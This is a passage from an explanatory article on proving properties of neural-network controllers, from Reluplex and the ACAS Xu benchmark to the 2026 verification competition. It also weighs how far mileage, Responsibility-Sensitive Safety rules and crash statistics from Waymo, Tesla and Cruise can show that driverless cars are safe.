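### A proof by hand

The networks consist of rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A network with two such units is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

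y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method is to pass intervals through the network, as Pulina and Tacchella did. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak, because it ignores that the two units cannot both output 1 for the same x.

Splitting the problem into cases gives a better bound. Each unit is either on, passing its sum through, or off:

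| First unit | Second unit | Inputs for which this happens | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| On | On | Only 0 | x − x = 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every permitted input, and y is at most 1 in each, which proves the bound.

Within each case the network is linear, so the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, can check it. But there can be too many cases to check one by one, since a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

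Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting by searching directly for a counterexample. Suppose someone claims that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1:

1. All values start at 0. A counterexample needs an output of at least 0.5, so Reluplex sets y to 0.5.
2. The two units must add up to y, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's incoming sum is still 0, which does not match its output, so it raises the sum to 0.5.
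4. The sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's sum becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0.
5. All the values now agree, so x = 0.5 disproves the claim.

This search needed no split. Reluplex splits a unit into on and off cases only after several attempts to repair it fail. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the property is proved. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

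### What Reluplex found

Earlier tools had managed networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
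| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

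Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. This property failed for 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That judgement may be reasonable, but it means that the original specification did not describe what the designers wanted.

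### From hours to seconds

The same ten properties are now a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, needed less than three seconds for more than half of the combinations.

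Some of the gain comes from graphics processors, but the methods have improved too. The winner bounds each unit with sloping lines instead of fixed intervals. In the two-unit example, for x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds gives exactly 1, which proves the property without considering separate cases. When the lines are too loose, the program splits the problem into cases, as IVAN does.

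### Few properties, and narrow ones

The ten properties cover only a small part of what a pilot would want from ACAS Xu. None of them requires the network to give good advice, or even to match the table, for every input. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could alter the advice, but only around five chosen inputs. They could prove robustness for all inputs only on small networks.

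Faster programs make it practical to check many more properties. A new specification format can express relations between two networks or two inputs, so engineers could require a retrained network to behave similarly to the old one. The 2026 competition included 100 new ACAS Xu problems in this format, and the winner settled them all. People still have to think of the properties, an objection John Fox raised to formal methods in 1993.

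Properties are harder to write for a robot that uses a camera. An engineer can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few distances and angles, but nobody can define "a person is ahead" in terms of pixels. Proofs about image networks therefore usually cover small changes to one picture. One set of problems in the competition concerns indoor robots that recognise objects while the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

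Researchers can partly avoid this problem by attaching a second network that generates camera images from a few meaningful numbers. In another set of problems, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images generated from its position and heading. Nine programs settled all 60, proving 59. These properties cover ranges of positions rather than single images, but the results apply to a real aircraft only if the generated images resemble what its camera would see.

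### The network and the aircraft together

A proof that the network advises "strong right" does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how fast they turn, what the intruder does and whether the next advice is equally good. The safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues account for how the aircraft move, but they apply to vertical advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining such proofs about motion with proofs about the network. One advantage of the network over the table is that its proofs cover every input in a range, while the table check covered only grid points.

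Researchers have since verified small controllers together with models of the machines they control. One set of competition problems combines a trained drone controller with a neural network that approximates the drone's motion in two dimensions. The property to be proved concerns a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep falling as the drone approaches its target. Two programs settled all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12.

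Another set covers control tasks with two to six state variables. A trained network marks some states as safe, and the verifier must prove or disprove that these states meet the safety conditions and that the controller keeps the system within them. Three programs settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

These results answer the objection for simple machines. The proof covers how the controlled system behaves over time, not just one output of a network. The proof still depends on the model of the machine, which for the drone is itself a trained approximation.

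### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network. If a proof shows that a score stays only just within its limit, the score on the aircraft's computer could exceed that limit.

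Reluplex itself had this weakness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. It regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. Engineers can protect against rounding errors by proving a stricter limit that leaves room for the largest possible error. Some tools account for rounding directly. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

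Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, gave none. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every program to produce a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

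### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties. Each property covered changes to a single image, from one pixel to all 150,528.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. On two small vision transformers with roughly 70,000 parameters each, the winner proved only 123 of 200 properties. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but some may be false, because ACT gave wrong answers on other problems and this set was not designed to expose false proofs. On traffic-sign networks with fewer than two million parameters, most of them restricted to +1 or −1, no program proved any property, although the winner found counterexamples to 36 of 45.

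Many recent robot models are built from transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs to GPT-2, a 2019 transformer language model with 124 million parameters, but covers only the attention calculations in its first two layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verifiers for large networks tend to be incomplete. They may fail to prove a property that holds, although any property they do prove is true.

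Robot models such as π0.5 have roughly three billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as VGG-16. They also produce long sequences of movements, while each VGG-16 proof concerns the classification of a single image.

Networks for walking robots are much smaller, often with a few hundred thousand parameters, so size alone does not prevent verification. Including the robot's motion in the proof is harder. The competition's combined proofs involved at most six state variables and a few thousand parameters. A quadruped with 12 joints has 36 state variables, counting the positions and velocities of its joints and body, and its equations of motion change whenever a foot touches the ground.

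## Driverless cars and how much testing can show

Driverless taxis are the largest public trial of learned control. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Its cars use trained networks to interpret the scene and choose a path. No verifier can yet prove how such networks will behave in traffic, so trust in the cars rests mainly on their driving record.

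### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a driverless fleet must travel without killing anyone to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation has four steps:

1. Suppose the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, so the chance of a death in any one mile is F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.
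2. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than this, a deathless run must have at most a 5% chance of happening by luck, so (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F), or about 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), which is 275 million miles.

Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A single death in the fleet's record raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

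Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that nobody could collect this evidence before selling the cars. Fleets are now much bigger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the company drove about 100 million more in the next six months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months. But Waymo's cars were already carrying paying passengers among other road users, so the company collected the evidence after the release it was supposed to justify.

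Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers can take much longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower, it would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take more than 50 years at Waymo's 2026 pace. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet at least matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

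Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but Waymo makes no claim about deaths alone. It considers its mileage too small to compare death rates, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. The benchmark of 1.09 would also be a poor match, because it covers all American roads and includes motorcycles and lorries.

### What a software update does to the count

The calculation assumes that the same driving system drove every mile, but companies keep changing their systems. Waymo's software flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings. The company then generates better alternatives, retrains the networks on them, tests the result in simulation and releases a new version.

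Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, took the strictest view of such changes in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that changing one line of the planning code means counting miles from zero again, because the change may have introduced a failure that the earlier miles could not reveal. If a version covers 50 million miles in three months without a death, that record alone shows only that its death rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

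Waymo instead pools data from all its versions. It points out that safety researchers also pool data on automatic braking systems from different manufacturers, and that recent miles dominate its total because the fleet has grown. The pooled average is a good estimate of how the fleet has performed so far, but it is much less informative about a version released last week, since a new fault could cause several crashes before it visibly changed an average over 271 million miles.

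A third approach combines the miles driven with the confidence people already had in the car's safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock considered only a car's mileage, though nobody would build one without taking many other precautions. The researcher's group has extended its method to cover changes to the car or its use. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way because the conclusion depends heavily on people's initial confidence.

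Developers partly fill the gap with simulation, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that method too. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash rate of one version perfectly. The next version does something odd once in 100 million situations, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers do not react as real ones would, the simulator misses the problem, and checking it against the old version would not have revealed this flaw.

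### Rules for never causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted driverless cars to have a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. They estimated that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving, so instead of relying on test miles they proposed explicit rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Bringsjord thought carmakers should hire logicians to produce verified limits, and RSS comes closer to such limits than most of the industry's work does.

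RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, an idea taken from the duty of care in law. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on every side can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it. Under RSS, a car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must slow down where it cannot see, and it must avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. Other drivers give right of way, so a car may not enforce its own by driving into someone who fails to yield.

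The rule for following another car shows how the mathematics works. The safe gap is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if this is negative. The car behind travels at speed v, may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front travels at speed w and brakes at no more than B. The first three terms are the worst-case stopping distance of the car behind, the same reasoning as in the proof for wheeled robots. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

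If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap between them must be 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. When the gap becomes smaller than this, the car behind has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder.

If designers assume that the car behind will also brake at 8 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 13 metres. Such assumptions determine whether the car drives timidly or dangerously close to others, and designers cannot derive them from a proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to discussions with regulators.

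### What the rules assume

The proof that nobody crashes requires every car to follow the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls this requirement unrealistic but considers RSS useful for working out who was responsible for a crash. The narrower guarantee, that a car following the rules will not be to blame, still needs limits on what others do. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops in almost no distance, so the 25 metres in the example can no longer be subtracted. The car behind would then crash unless it braked harder than the rule requires.

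Blame can also be hard to assign. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds reaction delays to the model and finds that the moment from which to judge a car's behaviour can differ between two cars in the same crash.

According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each rule also covers only a particular scenario, so engineers need a new rule and a new proof for each new kind of encounter. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for motion along the road, using the successor of the theorem prover that verified the wheeled robots. It also compiles the proved model into code and measures how well the model agrees with a simulator. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises the original RSS paper for expressing the rules as equations of motion, from which nobody could formally derive what the rules jointly permit or forbid. It therefore restates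 them in a deontic logic, like the one proposed for the hospital robots.

Perception is the most serious difficulty, as it is for other safety filters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using several sensing systems that fail independently. If two such systems each miss something dangerous once in 30,000 hours, they miss it together about once in a billion hours. Engineers can then test each system separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings.

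Mobileye's investor slides describe a version of this idea with three parts. A primary system predicts something, such as where the lane is, a guardian checks the prediction, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. If each part fails at most once in 10,000 cases, the combination fails at most about three times in 100 million. But this result assumes that the parts fail independently, an assumption only data can support. If 1% of the failures came from a cause that disables all three parts, such as blinding low sun, the combination would fail once in a million cases, more than 30 times as often.

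Mobileye has therefore kept both kinds of argument. Its slides list RSS among the system's analytic calculations, and *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) discusses the average time between failures as a key benchmark.

### How current systems combine learning and checks

RSS does not specify how a car chooses its actions, so engineers could use its rules to constrain a learned driving system. Several companies now do something similar.

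Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in four stages:

1. One network combines camera, lidar and radar readings into a list of objects and their properties, along with learned numerical codes that people cannot read.
2. A slower vision-language model, trained from Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn round anyway.
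3. A third network predicts what others will do and generates a path for the car.
4. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

The last stage is practical because the first produces a readable list of objects, and a checker can compare a path with a pedestrian's position far more easily than with millions of pixels. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the checking layer tests every path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo considers this layer essential because people cannot easily tell how a single network that turns pixels into steering reaches its decisions. The company's head of onboard software told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that large models still make things up and that a car cannot start over after a mistake.

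However, this layer differs from the proved filters for wheeled robots. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and methods inspired by generative AI. The limits it enforces may be explicit, but a trained component can misjudge whether a path breaks them. Waymo cites testing and its driving record as evidence for the layer, but neither post offers a proof.

NVIDIA, which sells driving software to carmakers, pairs an end-to-end network with a second, safety-certified system that does its own perception and planning. This is closer to the Simplex design, with the certified system as the trusted controller.

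Tesla has gone furthest towards a fully learned driving system. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes an October 2025 post in which Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data. A driver who meets a large puddle, for instance, has to weigh driving through it against briefly entering the oncoming lane. Elluswamy also thought that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. Engineers who set these boundaries by hand decide in advance what information each stage can pass on, whereas training a single network adjusts all the stages together. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* contrasts this approach with the modular, sensor-heavy systems of most competitors, which Elluswamy conceded may be easier to develop and debug at first.

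According to notes on Elluswamy's talk that month, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, the network has to reduce about two billion pieces of input, mostly from seven cameras over 30 seconds, to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla's cars can supply 500 years of driving data a day, so Tesla does not face the data shortage that holds back robot arms, although most of that driving is uneventful. The notes list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main unsolved challenges.

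### The crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. It counts them whoever was at fault. These are the results for all 271.3 million miles, in crashes per million miles:

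| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The ranges in the last column are based on the approximate number of Waymo crashes (3, 183 and 80) and treat the human rates as exact, though those are uncertain too. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes because people fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate for injury crashes would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

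The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the about 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. A careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind, though Waymo does not break these crashes down by fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% qualified. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)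 reports that Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% that reflects only the uncertainty in Waymo's count. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The IIHS reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about any single percentage.

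Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better brakes and warning systems. Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles suggest that this explains little of the difference. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

The evidence is strong that Waymo's fleet injures fewer people per mile than the average driver on the streets where it operates. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and Waymo acknowledges that nobody has the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers. The results do not yet extend to freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, or to snow, which is rare in its cities.

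### Why comparing companies says little about learning

Waymo and Tesla may not be a clean comparison of checked and unchecked learning. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles. It put their crash rate at about four times the human rate by Tesla's own benchmark, and eight times by one based on NHTSA figures, which assumes human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles.

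Both ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The NHTSA benchmark is close to the national number of crashes per mile, but a fleet's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, and a typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The comparable national figure is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles. Companies also have to report minor contacts that people seldom report. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, about three would remain, which is about as many as human drivers would have had at the IIHS rate. A count that small is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to nearly three times it.

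Later crash counts are no easier to interpret. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* attributes a low monthly crash count in Tesla's reports to the small number of its cars in service. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, but the mix does not show how often any company's cars crash.

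Even perfect mileage data would not isolate the effect of learned control on safety. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, can get advice from remote staff, and operate only in selected cities. Tesla's cars rely on cameras. Any of these differences could explain a gap in crash rates, and no company runs a hand-designed controller on the same cars and streets for comparison.

### A pedestrian under the car

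On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her beneath it. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the collision software.

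Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, and engineers could trace the decision afterwards. The car chose wrongly here because it had misjudged what it had hit and where the woman was. A rule about safe distances would not have helped, because such a rule only covers how a car avoids a collision, and the woman was already under the car.

Average crash rates are also poor at revealing a fault like this. Waymo's cars have had about one crash with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had 21. If a hidden fault added one more per 100 million miles, the fleet would still have about 90% fewer such crashes than human drivers, even though the fault would injure someone whenever its conditions came up. To rule it out, engineers would need a specification such as "never move off while a person may be under the car", and sensors that can detect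 someone there.
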